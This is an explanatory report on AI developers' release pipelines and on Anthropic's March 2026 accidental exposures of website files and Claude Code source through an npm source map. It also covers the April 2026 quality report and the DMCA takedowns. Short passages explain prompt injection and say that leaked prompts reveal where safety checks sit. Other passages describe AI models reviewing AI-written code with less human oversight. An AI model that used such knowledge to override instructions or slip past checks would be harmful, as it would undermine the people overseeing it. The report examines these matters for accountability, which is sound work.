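# How AI developers build and release software, and how leaks of their code affect trust and accountability

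## How software reaches users, and how internal material escapes

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer their models through websites, phone apps and programs that customers install on their own machines. The installed programs include coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These can run in a terminal, a text window where the user types commands, and they send requests to a model on the company's servers. The companies keep much of the material behind these products private, including source code, passwords and plans for the next model.

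A leak occurs when internal material becomes available, by any route, to people its owner did not intend to have it. A leak is an accidental exposure if the developer made the material public by mistake. An intrusion occurs when an outsider gains access to systems without permission, whether or not they copy anything. An intrusion can therefore happen without a leak, and many leaks involve no intruder.

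### One release, from edit to installation

Suppose an engineer wants to fix a bug in a command-line tool written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which programmers label the type of data each variable holds. The engineer edits the source code, or has an AI model edit it, and submits the change to a repository, the shared store that keeps every version of the code. A colleague or an automated checker reviews the change, and after approval the engineer merges it into the main version. Review is the first step in the release pipeline, the steps that turn source code into software on a user's machine. The later steps are building, testing, packaging, signing and publishing.

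Machines do most of the work after the merge. JavaScript developers usually publish through npm, a public registry where they upload packages of code that anyone can download. In the sample release script in npm's current guide, when an engineer marks a version of the code with a tag such as "v2.1.0", a cloud machine fetches the code, downloads the other packages it depends on, builds the program, runs the tests and publishes the result. The machine also needs a credential to publish. Many developers have stored a long-lived token, in effect a password. Under the newer method in npm's guide, the build service issues a credential that works only for that one workflow and soon expires.

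The build step joins the source files into one and removes the type labels, which plain JavaScript lacks. It also compresses the code. According to Chrome for Developers' *DevTools Tips*, build tools put everything on a single line, remove unneeded characters and shorten variable names.

The next step is packaging, in which the publishing command gathers files into an archive and uploads it. According to npm, the command includes every file in the folder by default, apart from a few types that it always skips. Any internal files in the folder can therefore leak unless developers narrow the selection by listing the files to include or the files to leave out. Developers can never reuse a version number, even after withdrawing the package, so they can repair a bad release only by issuing another under a new number.

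The npm registry signs each package's name, version and checksum, which is a short fingerprint of the contents, so a user's computer can detect whether someone altered the archive on its way. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where, how and from which source a package was built. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares it to the history of ownership that an art historian traces for a painting. npm creates attestations automatically for some releases, but not for packages from private repositories, so a company that keeps its code closed cannot offer one this way. A badly packed archive still gets a valid signature, and neither the signature nor the attestation shows whether the archive contains a file that the developer meant to leave out.

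Since May 2026, developers have been able to hold an archive in a queue before release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) reports that since September, maintainers cannot approve the archive until a malware scan has finished.

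Installation takes one command. The user's computer downloads the archive, checks it against the checksum and unpacks it, along with every package it depends on. The user then has a copy of everything the developer put in the archive.

### Source maps

Compressed code is small, but it makes errors hard to trace. Here are three lines from an imaginary tool as an engineer might write them:

```typescript
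// Ask the user before deleting more than ten files
const needsApproval = (fileCount: number): boolean =>
  fileCount > 10;
```

A build tool could reduce them to this:

```javascript
const n=e=>e>10;
```

Both versions do the same thing. A reader of the short one can see that it compares a number with ten, but not that the number is a count of files or that the result determines whether the tool asks for permission. Losing such information across hundreds of thousands of lines makes the code slow, but not impossible, to read.

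Compressed code also hampers the developer's own engineers, because when the program crashes, the error report points to a position in one enormous line. A source map is a debugging file that links such positions back to the original code. In the example from web.dev's *What are source maps?*, the entry "65 -> 2:2" means that the word at position 65 of the compressed code comes from line 2, column 2 of the original.

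Besides positions, a source map can contain the original code. The Ecma International standard defines a "sources" list, which gives the name or web address of each original file, and an optional "sourcesContent" list, which holds the files' full text. Anyone who obtains a map that includes this text has the source code, comments included. A map with only addresses exposes the code only if those addresses are open to the public.

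Users do not need the source map to run the program. A developer can keep it in-house and use it to decode crash reports on a server, which the standard lists as one of its purposes. However, an example command in the esbuild manual distributed by Debian writes the compressed program and its map to the same folder. If the developer using esbuild, a common build tool, then publishes that folder with the publishing command's default settings, the map goes out with the program. A stray map in an npm package led to the exposure of Claude Code's source in March 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*.

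### What a developer has to lose

Source code is only part of what an AI developer holds, and the consequences of a leak depend heavily on which part gets out.

| Material | What it is | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Client code | The program on the user's machine | A readable account of how the product works, traces of unreleased features, help in finding flaws |
| Agent harness | The program around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions; often part of the client | A design to copy, and knowledge of where the safety checks sit |
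| System prompts | Standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text | Wording that helps an attacker write text to override them |
| Server and training code | The programs that run the service and produce the models | Methods that rivals cannot see from outside, and possible ways into systems with customer data |
| Credentials | Passwords, tokens and keys | Entry to whatever they open, until the owner cancels them |
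| Unpublished documents | Plans, draft announcements, internal messages | Advance knowledge of products and strategy, sometimes personal information |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | The model itself, to run or retrain beyond the developer's control |

People disagree about how much the loss of client code matters. After the Claude Code exposure, one commenter quoted by InfoQ called the material a reference manual for designing an agent. Another replied that anyone who wanted it already had it, since the program contained the prompts as plain text and the code in compressed form. That is true, but the original names, comments and file structure make the code much easier to understand. OpenAI publishes the source of its Codex command-line tool under an open licence, so a leak of that code would reveal very little.

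In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or a code comment. A leak that reveals the system prompt and where the defences are leaves the attacker with less to guess.

Some losses are also easier to repair than others. A developer can cancel a stolen password in minutes and rewrite a leaked prompt in a day, but it can't recall copied weights or source code. The source code does lose value as the developer changes the product.

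### Routes of escape

Developers sometimes publish internal material by accident. Around 1996, Electronic Arts put the source code of its game FIFA 97 on the demo disc. In *Publishing what you mean to publish*, the security researcher Adam Baldwin reported finding passwords, authentication tokens and test data with credit card numbers in npm packages. He also described how even careful programmers can publish secrets. A programmer lists a file of secrets in ".gitignore", which keeps files out of the repository and which npm also uses to exclude files from a release. If the programmer later adds an ".npmignore" file, which applies only to packaging, and does not copy the old entries across, npm reads only the new list and the next release contains the secrets.

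**Open storage.** Companies keep files on their own servers and in rented cloud storage, where a setting determines whether only staff can open them or anyone with the address can. If the setting is wrong, a stranger who finds the address can read the files even though nobody published them. It can be hard to distinguish this from a break-in. In 2021, for example, source code leaked from a Nissan North America server whose username and password were both still "admin".

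In a **supply-chain attack**, the attacker reaches the target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. InfoQ reported that on March 31, 2026, malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code and many other programs use, were available on npm for about three hours. They carried a remote access trojan, a hidden program that gives an attacker control of a machine. Such attacks endanger developers as well as users. In npm's sample script, the same machine downloads the dependencies and then builds and publishes the product, so a malicious dependency could copy source code, steal credentials or alter the program before the registry signs it.

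In a **direct intrusion**, an outsider enters the developer's own systems, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. Intruders can go unnoticed for a long time. The hacker who took the source code of Half-Life 2 from the game company Valve in 2003 had entered its network months earlier. Attackers also combine routes, for example by using a supply-chain attack to collect passwords for an intrusion.

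Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have access to internal material and need only a reason to misuse it. The code of iBoot, the program that starts Apple's devices, appeared on GitHub in February 2018 after an Apple employee had taken it. The copy dated from 2016, and Apple had restructured the program by the time it leaked.

How serious a leak is depends on more than how the material got out. The words "leak", "hack" and "breach" often blur three separate questions: whether a mistake or an attack caused the event, whether anyone copied the material, and whether it included personal data, which would put customers or staff at risk. Files in open storage may sit unnoticed for months, and access logs, if the owner kept them, can show whether a stranger opened them. By contrast, mirrors and other third parties copy each public npm release as soon as it appears, according to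 Baldwin, who advises developers to treat any secret in it as compromised. Anthropic said that human error caused the Claude Code exposure and that it involved no customer data or credentials, but this does not rule out thousands of strangers having copied the code.

### Trust and accountability

The usual academic definition of trust comes from a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, even if the truster cannot check or control what it does. Trust in this model depends on judgements of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, meaning its adherence to acceptable principles. These judgements can differ, and ability is judged separately for each kind of task, so a customer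 may think a developer is excellent at building models but careless with files. A packaging mistake bears most directly on ability, whereas a misleading statement about it afterwards would bear on integrity, which depends partly on whether words match actions. The paper also distinguishes trust from cooperation. People will deal with a party they distrust if they lack alternatives or if outside controls protect them, so a company that keeps its customers after a leak may still have lost their trust. The model concerns trust between individuals inside an organisation, so it applies to a company and its customers only by analogy.

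*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and they need only be possible. Describing such a relationship means establishing who answers, to whom, for what conduct and why they are obliged to. In a large organisation it is often difficult to establish who should answer, because a decision passes through many hands and no single person may have caused the result. Bovens did not count transparency alone as accountability, since publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. By this standard, a developer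 that publishes a frank account of a leak is transparent, but it is accountable only if some body can demand further answers and act on them. Bovens was writing about European public institutions. For a private AI company, the forums are chiefly courts, regulators, investors and customers with contracts to enforce.

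## What AI developers say about how they write and ship code

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 to sell shares to the public, includes two figures on how the company writes software. Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, as Montoro reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). In the three months to September 30, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to the filing as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

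Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more credible than a remark in an interview. They are still hard to interpret. As Montoro pointed out, Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also did not explain how much of Claude's code reaches users without a person reworking it.

### How much code the models write

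According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI research, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

An increase from eight times to more than 45 times would mean that output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. That is possible, because newer models work for longer without help. But the two documents may also measure output differently. The essay describes the typical engineer, while the filing gives an average, which a few people running thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could pull far above the typical level.

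The filing's two figures are only loosely consistent. People wrote nearly all of the code in 2024. If they still wrote as much by hand and Claude wrote the rest, a 45-fold rise would put Claude's share at about 98%. The share would be even higher if engineers now mostly direct and review, as Anthropic says they do. So "more than 90%" is either a very cautious figure or measures something else.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic conceded that they measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold rise was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

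Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes an earlier version of the claim. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood, an AI safety research group, estimated that AI wrote nearer 50% of merged lines across the company, based partly on private conversations with staff. Counting single-use scripts might have brought the share closer to 90%. Redwood also guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

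That guess was about 2025 models, and the staff poll suggests that the gain has grown since. Redwood also asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more credible document, with details of what the company was counting. The number appeared in the prospectus, a more credible document, a year later, but the details are still missing.

These numbers all describe a company that sells the tool, but its customers may also be moving toward AI-written code. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it, said he asked a couple of hundred founders at the start-up programme Y Combinator to raise a hand if Claude Code wrote all their code. About half did. When he asked who used no AI-written code, one person raised a hand. These founders ran very small, very new companies and were at a talk by the toolmaker, so their answers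 are weak evidence about software firms in general.

### From writing code to checking it

In June 2026 Cherny told a conference that he had not written a line of code by hand for about eight months and that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code". As Lichtenberg reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (2026), Cherny said that automating one stage had only moved the delay to the next. Once Claude wrote the code, people could not review it fast enough. Anthropic then had a team of Claude instances, each with a different persona, review every pull request (a set of edits submitted for approval), though a human still gave the final approval. Cherny called the method expensive and said it caught "pretty much every bug".

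Maintenance and security became the next constraints. Anthropic now runs automated Claude routines that gradually tidy the code, and a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities on a schedule. Cherny told Platformer that coding is "solved" only for the kind he does, on small and fairly new programs. The model still makes mistakes on the large, complicated codebases of customers such as NASA.

A few weeks after the conference, two of Cherny's colleagues gave a different answer about human approval. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar whether a person reviews every line that goes into Claude Code. Wu said a named code owner reviews every change to the core of the product by hand, including changes to the system prompt. Claude does the whole review for the "outer layers". The team had spent more than six months working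 toward this arrangement, so Cherny's remark in June was probably a simplification.

Wu said that people reviewed everything at first. Once the automated reviewer was catching all the problems in certain files, the team stopped requiring human review of them. After an incident, engineers find the pull requests that caused it and add them to a test set, so that later versions of the reviewer don't miss the same kind of mistake.

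This is a sensible way to extend trust to a machine, but the team can only know that Claude catches everything if someone else is also checking. Once people stop reading those files, the team will discover a mistake that Claude misses only when a test fails or a user complains.

Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over every earlier change and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. The rest would still have reached users. That is a much lower share than "pretty much every bug", but the test was harder because each of those bugs had already got past the engineers and checks of the time.

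Some of the company's evidence about quality also comes from Claude. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. Many staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Neither measure gives the defect rate, which is the number of faults that reach users divided by the number of changes.

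It is even harder to learn how carefully people review code before approving it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. If each engineer now produces 45 times as much code, colleagues would need 45 times as long to read all of it as closely as before. Presumably they are instead skimming more or leaving more to automated review. The records don't show whether a reviewer spent an hour or ten seconds on an approval, and Cherny and Wu gave no figures for how long approvals take or how often people refuse them.

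The shift also affects accountability. Claude Tag, an agent that works from the company's Slack channels, now lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests, according to Wu. Bovens worried about decisions that involve many people, but when one model writes a change and another approves it, there may be no person involved. The code owners partly address this, because at least one person is responsible for reviewing changes to the core of the product.

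### How releases reach users

Claude Code's version numbers give a rough idea of how often Anthropic releases updates. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, lists version 2.1.101 on April 10, 2026 and version 2.1.116 on April 20. That is three releases every two days, or fewer if Anthropic skipped some version numbers.

Anthropic gives new features to its staff first, a practice software companies call dogfooding and Anthropic calls "ant fooding". Wu told Willison that all employees and some early customers can try a feature, and that it goes to the public only if enough of them keep using it. Auto mode lets Claude act without asking permission at each step while a second model checks its actions. Anthropic used it internally from January 2026 and released it to the public on March 24.

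The usage threshold measures whether people like a feature, not whether it is safe. For auto mode, Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the feature. Staff use would not reveal a stray source map in the package either.

Developers often ship code before turning it on. A feature flag is a switch, usually controlled from the company's servers, that determines whether code already on the user's machine will run. The company can turn a feature on for staff, then for a small share of customers, then for everyone, and turn it off again if something breaks. Every copy of the program contains the unfinished feature before it launches, which is one reason leaked client code can reveal product plans.

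Developers can easily roll back a change if it is controlled by a switch or runs on a server. To fix an installed program, they have to publish a new release, which reaches only the machines that install it.

Developers can make and ship large changes nearly as fast as small ones. Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. Bun's developer used Claude to rewrite it in another programming language in six days, a job Cherny said would have taken a team of engineers about a year. According to Willison, the public version of Claude Code seems to have switched to the rewritten Bun on June 17. But when he suggested on stage in July that the company was not shipping it yet, Shihipar replied only that the company was shipping it internally. At this pace, even a team member may not know exactly what customers are running.

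### The April 2026 quality report

In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code had got worse. Nolan (2026) covered the complaints in the business press on April 14, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. On April 23 Anthropic published an explanation that traced the decline to three separate changes.

| Change | Purpose | Result | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default "effort" setting of medium instead of high | Shorter waits, since long thinking could make the program look frozen | Less intelligent answers | March 4 to April 7 |
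| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper return to an old session | A bug that removed reasoning at every later turn | March 26 to April 10 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | Shorter answers from a wordy new model | Worse code | April 16 to April 20 |

The first change deliberately traded some quality for speed. The effort setting determines how long Claude thinks before it answers, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company announced the change inside the program and, when users complained, added notices and a more visible selector, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind the drop in quality. More testing would not have helped much, because the tests had already shown that drop.

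The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes repeated requests cheaper, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. Since the cache was gone after an hour's pause, the engineers tried to save money by dropping the old reasoning once at that point and then carrying on as normal. But the program kept dropping it with every later message. If the user typed something while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

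Claude kept working with less and less record of what it had been trying to do, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Each deletion also made the conversation differ from the cached copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

The bug had got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. It appeared only when someone resumed an old session, which tests can easily miss. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

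After human and model reviewers missed the bug, Anthropic gave the faulty change to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7, released three weeks after the bug went out, found it when it could read all the related code. The older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic did not disclose who wrote the change, but by Cherny's account Claude had been writing all of Claude Code since late 2025, which would mean that Claude wrote the bug.

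The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but the tests were too narrow. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. When one of these showed a 3% drop in performance, they immediately withdrew the instruction.

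Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests showed nothing wrong. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline.

Anthropic promised that more staff would use exactly the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the product less intelligent would get a longer trial and a gradual rollout. The company also reset every subscriber's usage limits. In July, Wu and Shihipar described a code owner for the system prompt and a growing set of tests, which fits these promises, but Wu said the team still did not have "complete confidence" that a given edit improves the results.

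By then the team had cut the prompt by 80% for its newest models because it found that too many instructions constrained them. In guidance quoted by Willison, OpenAI similarly reported that leaner system prompts for its own models raised scores in a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%.

The April report is unusually specific for a disclosure, giving dates, causes and the names of the checks that failed. It omits the number of people affected, and a list of the checks that a bug passed cannot show whether someone rushed one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

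Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may well be true of the models, but the company had deliberately lowered a default setting, and its statement would have been little comfort to the customers affected. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the bug was a failure of ability, while the complaints about "gaslighting" concerned integrity.

### Open and closed clients

Customers could not easily check Anthropic's explanation because Claude Code is closed source. OpenAI's Codex tool is openly licensed, so anyone can read each change to it. If Claude Code had been open too, a user could have compared the versions from before and after April 16 and found the new word limits. An outside programmer might also have spotted the reasoning bug sooner than Anthropic did, because the bug was in the client, which was sending the wrong request to the server. But an open client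 would still leave the model and servers private, so an experiment run on a server would be just as hard to see.

The choice is mostly commercial. Both companies charge for access to their models, so OpenAI can give the client away and still earn money when people use it. In return, it can get bug reports from people who have read the code.

Keeping the client's source code closed protects the work that goes into the agent harness. Anthropic spends time before each model release adjusting the harness to suit the new model, and competitors could copy the result if they could read the code.

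The protection is weaker than it looks, at least for prompts. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat product but not those for Claude Code. Willison told Wu that he gets the Claude Code prompts anyway by running a proxy, a program that records what passes between the client and the server. He would rather the company published them because he considers them the best documentation of what the tool can do. Wu said she would write it down as a feature request.

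## Two accidental exposures at Anthropic in March 2026

Anthropic had already published Claude Code's prompts once by mistake when Willison asked Wu to publish them. At the end of March 2026, the company uploaded the program's source code, including the prompts, to npm. A few days earlier, a reporter had told Anthropic that thousands of unpublished files behind its website were open to anyone who knew how to request them. In both cases the software made files public by default, and nobody broke in.

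### Unpublished files behind the website

Anthropic's staff write posts and upload images and documents for its website in an off-the-shelf content management system (CMS). The system kept all this material in a central store that required no login. Visitors to the website saw only the finished pages, but anyone with some technical knowledge could query the store directly and download the rest.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* on March 26 that close to 3,000 files were available this way, although they had never appeared on the company's news or research pages. The estimate came from Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who examined the material at her magazine's request. Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX had separately found documents in the store.

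Most of the files seemed to be banners, logos and other leftovers from old posts. But they also included a plan for an invitation-only retreat for the heads of European companies, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, the draft already had headings and a publication date. Anthropic described Mythos in the draft as its most powerful model and well ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. The company planned to offer it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their code before attackers had anything similar.

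After Nolan asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. The company had wanted to be deliberate about the release, but the leak meant it could not choose when to announce the model.

Security specialists who studied the store told Nolan that the CMS made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting, and that Anthropic had apparently forgotten to change it for some documents. The company's spokesperson blamed "an issue with one of our external CMS tools" and "human error in the CMS configuration". The second explanation fits better, because the tool seems to have worked as designed. The spokesperson also said that Claude and Anthropic's other AI tools were not involved.

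Anthropic closed the store to the public on the day it heard about the problem. Nolan's reports do not give the date the files first became available or the number of outsiders who downloaded them. At least two researchers found documents separately, so others may have too. Nolan also noted that AI coding tools make such searches much easier, because they can crawl a site and work out how a company names its files.

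The spokesperson said the files were early drafts and did not involve customer data, core infrastructure or AI systems. This assurance did not cover staff data, and at least one file title contained personal information about an employee.

### How the source code got out

The second exposure began with a routine update, Claude Code version 2.1.88. Anthropic builds the program with Bun, which creates source maps by default, according to InfoQ. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reported that the map for this release was 59.8 MB. The compressed program was about 13 MB a few releases later, so the map was probably more than four times the program's size.

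Creating the map was normal. The mistake came during packaging, when no rule kept the map out of the archive. Outside analysts mostly blame a missing line in the ".npmignore" file or a missing list of files to include.

*VibeGuard* (2026), a paper about a scanner for AI-written software, recreated this situation in a test project. The project had a map containing the source text, build settings that turned maps on, and no ".npmignore" file. The scanner raised ten warnings, two of them critical. The experiment shows that these settings are enough to expose a program's source, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's settings were the same.

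Anthropic has said less about the cause. According to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), Cherny wrote on X that the release process involved a few manual steps and that the team had done one incorrectly. In the posts quoted in the press, he did not say which step, but it might have been removing the map or checking the contents of the archive before uploading it.

NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* attributed the leak to a known bug in Bun that creates maps even when the developer has turned them off. Cherny denied this, calling the leak "just a developer error" in a reply quoted in huizhou92's *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*. He had some reason to defend Bun, which Anthropic owns, but blaming his own team made the company look little better. The bug could explain why the map existed, but not why it was included in the package.

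Paz thought that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that Anthropic denied this too. If the company is right, its normal process let through a stray file several times the size of the product. Its denial is consistent with Cherny's account if the manual step was the only safeguard against such a mistake.

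Anthropic seems to have had an automated check for a smaller kind of leak. huizhou92 noticed that programmers had written "capybara", a model's codename, as a string of numbers in a joke feature unrelated to the model. They probably did this because a scanner searched each build for codenames and would have flagged the word. If so, the check did not stop Anthropic from releasing a source map that let anyone read those same names.

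Apple has made the same kind of mistake. According to Nolan, it launched a redesigned App Store website in late 2025 with its debugging files still active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code.

### Dates, the archive and earlier leaks

According to hari7261's *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), npm's records date the release to 22:36 UTC on March 30, mid-afternoon in San Francisco. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also gives March 30. Many other accounts give March 31. VentureBeat reported that the package went live that morning, and Anthropic said in a statement that day that the release had happened "earlier today". npm records release times automatically, so its records are more reliable than a press report or a hurried statement.

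The map was discovered on March 31. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, had posted about it on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time, almost ten hours after the release. According to the registry's times, the malicious packages in the unrelated attack on axios appeared nearly two hours after version 2.1.88, not hours before the leak, as VentureBeat reported. The map was already public by then, but nobody had announced it.

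Accounts differ on what the source map contained. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that it pointed to a zip archive of the code in Anthropic's cloud storage, and InfoQ gives the same account. In AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code Source Code Leaked* (2026), a programmer who uses the tool every day says that Bun's source maps themselves contain the full original code. NodeSource says that this map both contained the code and referred to the archive.

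The source map almost certainly contained the code. The security vendor Penligent noted that developers who posted early copies said they had reconstructed the code from the map. The standard format has a field for the full text of each source file but none for an archive of the whole project. The map was also large enough to hold the code, since 512,000 lines at 40 characters each would come to about 20 MB, a third of the map's size.

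Shou's post also linked to an archive. Its address ended in "r2.dev", a domain Cloudflare provides for files that its customers choose to make public. Axios and InfoQ say the storage was Anthropic's, but the address alone shows only that the owner used Cloudflare. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Shou decoded the files and then published them, so the archive may have been Shou's own copy. If it belonged to Anthropic, the company made two mistakes, and withdrawing the npm package would have fixed only one. Anthropic mentioned only the packaging, which fits the simpler explanation that the archive was Shou's.

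Accounts also differ on how often this had happened before. Nolan reported that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic removed it. The next month the company sent GitHub a copyright notice about Claude Code, and GitHub (2025) applied it to 15 repositories. The notice may have concerned copies from that leak or code that outsiders had reverse-engineered.

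Axios and NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) both count the March 2026 exposure as the second. InfoQ says it was "reportedly the third", but it also mentions several 2025 versions with full maps, so it may be counting two faulty releases from the same period as separate incidents. There is good evidence for one earlier episode, which probably affected more than one release. Anthropic had therefore fixed this fault about a year earlier but did not prevent it from recurring.

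### Withdrawal and explanation

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 and released 2.1.89 about 15 hours after Shou's post. According to hari7261, the registry still listed the faulty version on April 5 but returned an error to anyone who tried to download it, and the latest release contained no map. The withdrawal stopped npm from supplying more copies, but developers had begun sharing the code on GitHub within hours of the discovery.

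In its statement to the press, Anthropic called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and promised measures to prevent a repeat.

Cherny wrote that such mistakes are never one person's fault and come from "the process, the culture, or the infra", as quoted in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. He said the team had already improved the automation and would make a couple more changes.

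Cherny's explanation is more useful than the official one, because someone will eventually get any manual step wrong. It also gives engineers a reason to report their own mistakes. But it is too short for outsiders to judge the fix. By April 5, Anthropic had not published an incident report, and its notes on the next four releases did not mention the source map. The April report on Claude Code's quality, by contrast, listed the checks that had missed the bug it described.

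### The copyright takedowns

Anthropic then tried to remove the copies. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, a copyright owner can send a website a notice asking it to take down infringing material, and no judge reviews the request first.

A fork on GitHub is a personal copy of a repository that stays linked to the original. When GitHub takes down a repository in response to a copyright notice, it disables the forks only if the notice explicitly includes them, a rule it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). In its notice, Anthropic named a repository containing the leaked code and said that most of the forks infringed to the same extent. Because the network formed by the repository and its forks had more than 100 repositories, GitHub disabled all of them, about 8,100 in total, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

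Many of these repositories contained nothing from the leak. Developers who had forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which it uses for examples, documentation and bug reports, also received takedown notices. The named repository was presumably part of the same network of forks. One developer, known as Theo, had a fork taken down in which he had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for Claude.

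Cherny said this was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). GitHub could then restore the other roughly 8,000 repositories.

Reports often misdescribe the figure of 8,100. Jenkins's title presents it as a number of notices, but GitHub processed only 2,661 notices in all of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Those notices affected 47,228 repositories, so Anthropic's request briefly disabled about a sixth as many repositories as GitHub had taken down the year before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeated a Wall Street Journal report that more than 8,000 copies and adaptations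 of the leaked material had been removed. The later cut to 97 suggests that most of them were not copies of the leak.

The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the episode DMCA abuse and said it was illegal to file a takedown against something that infringes no copyright, which is probably too strong. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, the law provides for damages against someone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. If Cherny is right that the company made a mistake, it did not knowingly misrepresent anything. But the guide also asks people to investigate thoroughly before they file, and checking a sample of the forks would probably have revealed the problem.

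The takedowns did not contain the leak. In early April the code was still available in a public repository with more than 82,000 forks, according to The Hacker News. That figure may overstate the number of copies of the original code, since some people were probably forking a rewritten version.

Criminals also took advantage of the demand for copies. The security company Zscaler found a repository that claimed to offer the leaked code but installed Vidar, a program that steals data, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's machine. Researchers also worried when an unknown user registered five npm package names that the leaked code relied on, because an attacker could later have added malware to those packages. But Anthropic had apparently reserved the names itself to prevent this.

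### Rewrites and the question of ownership

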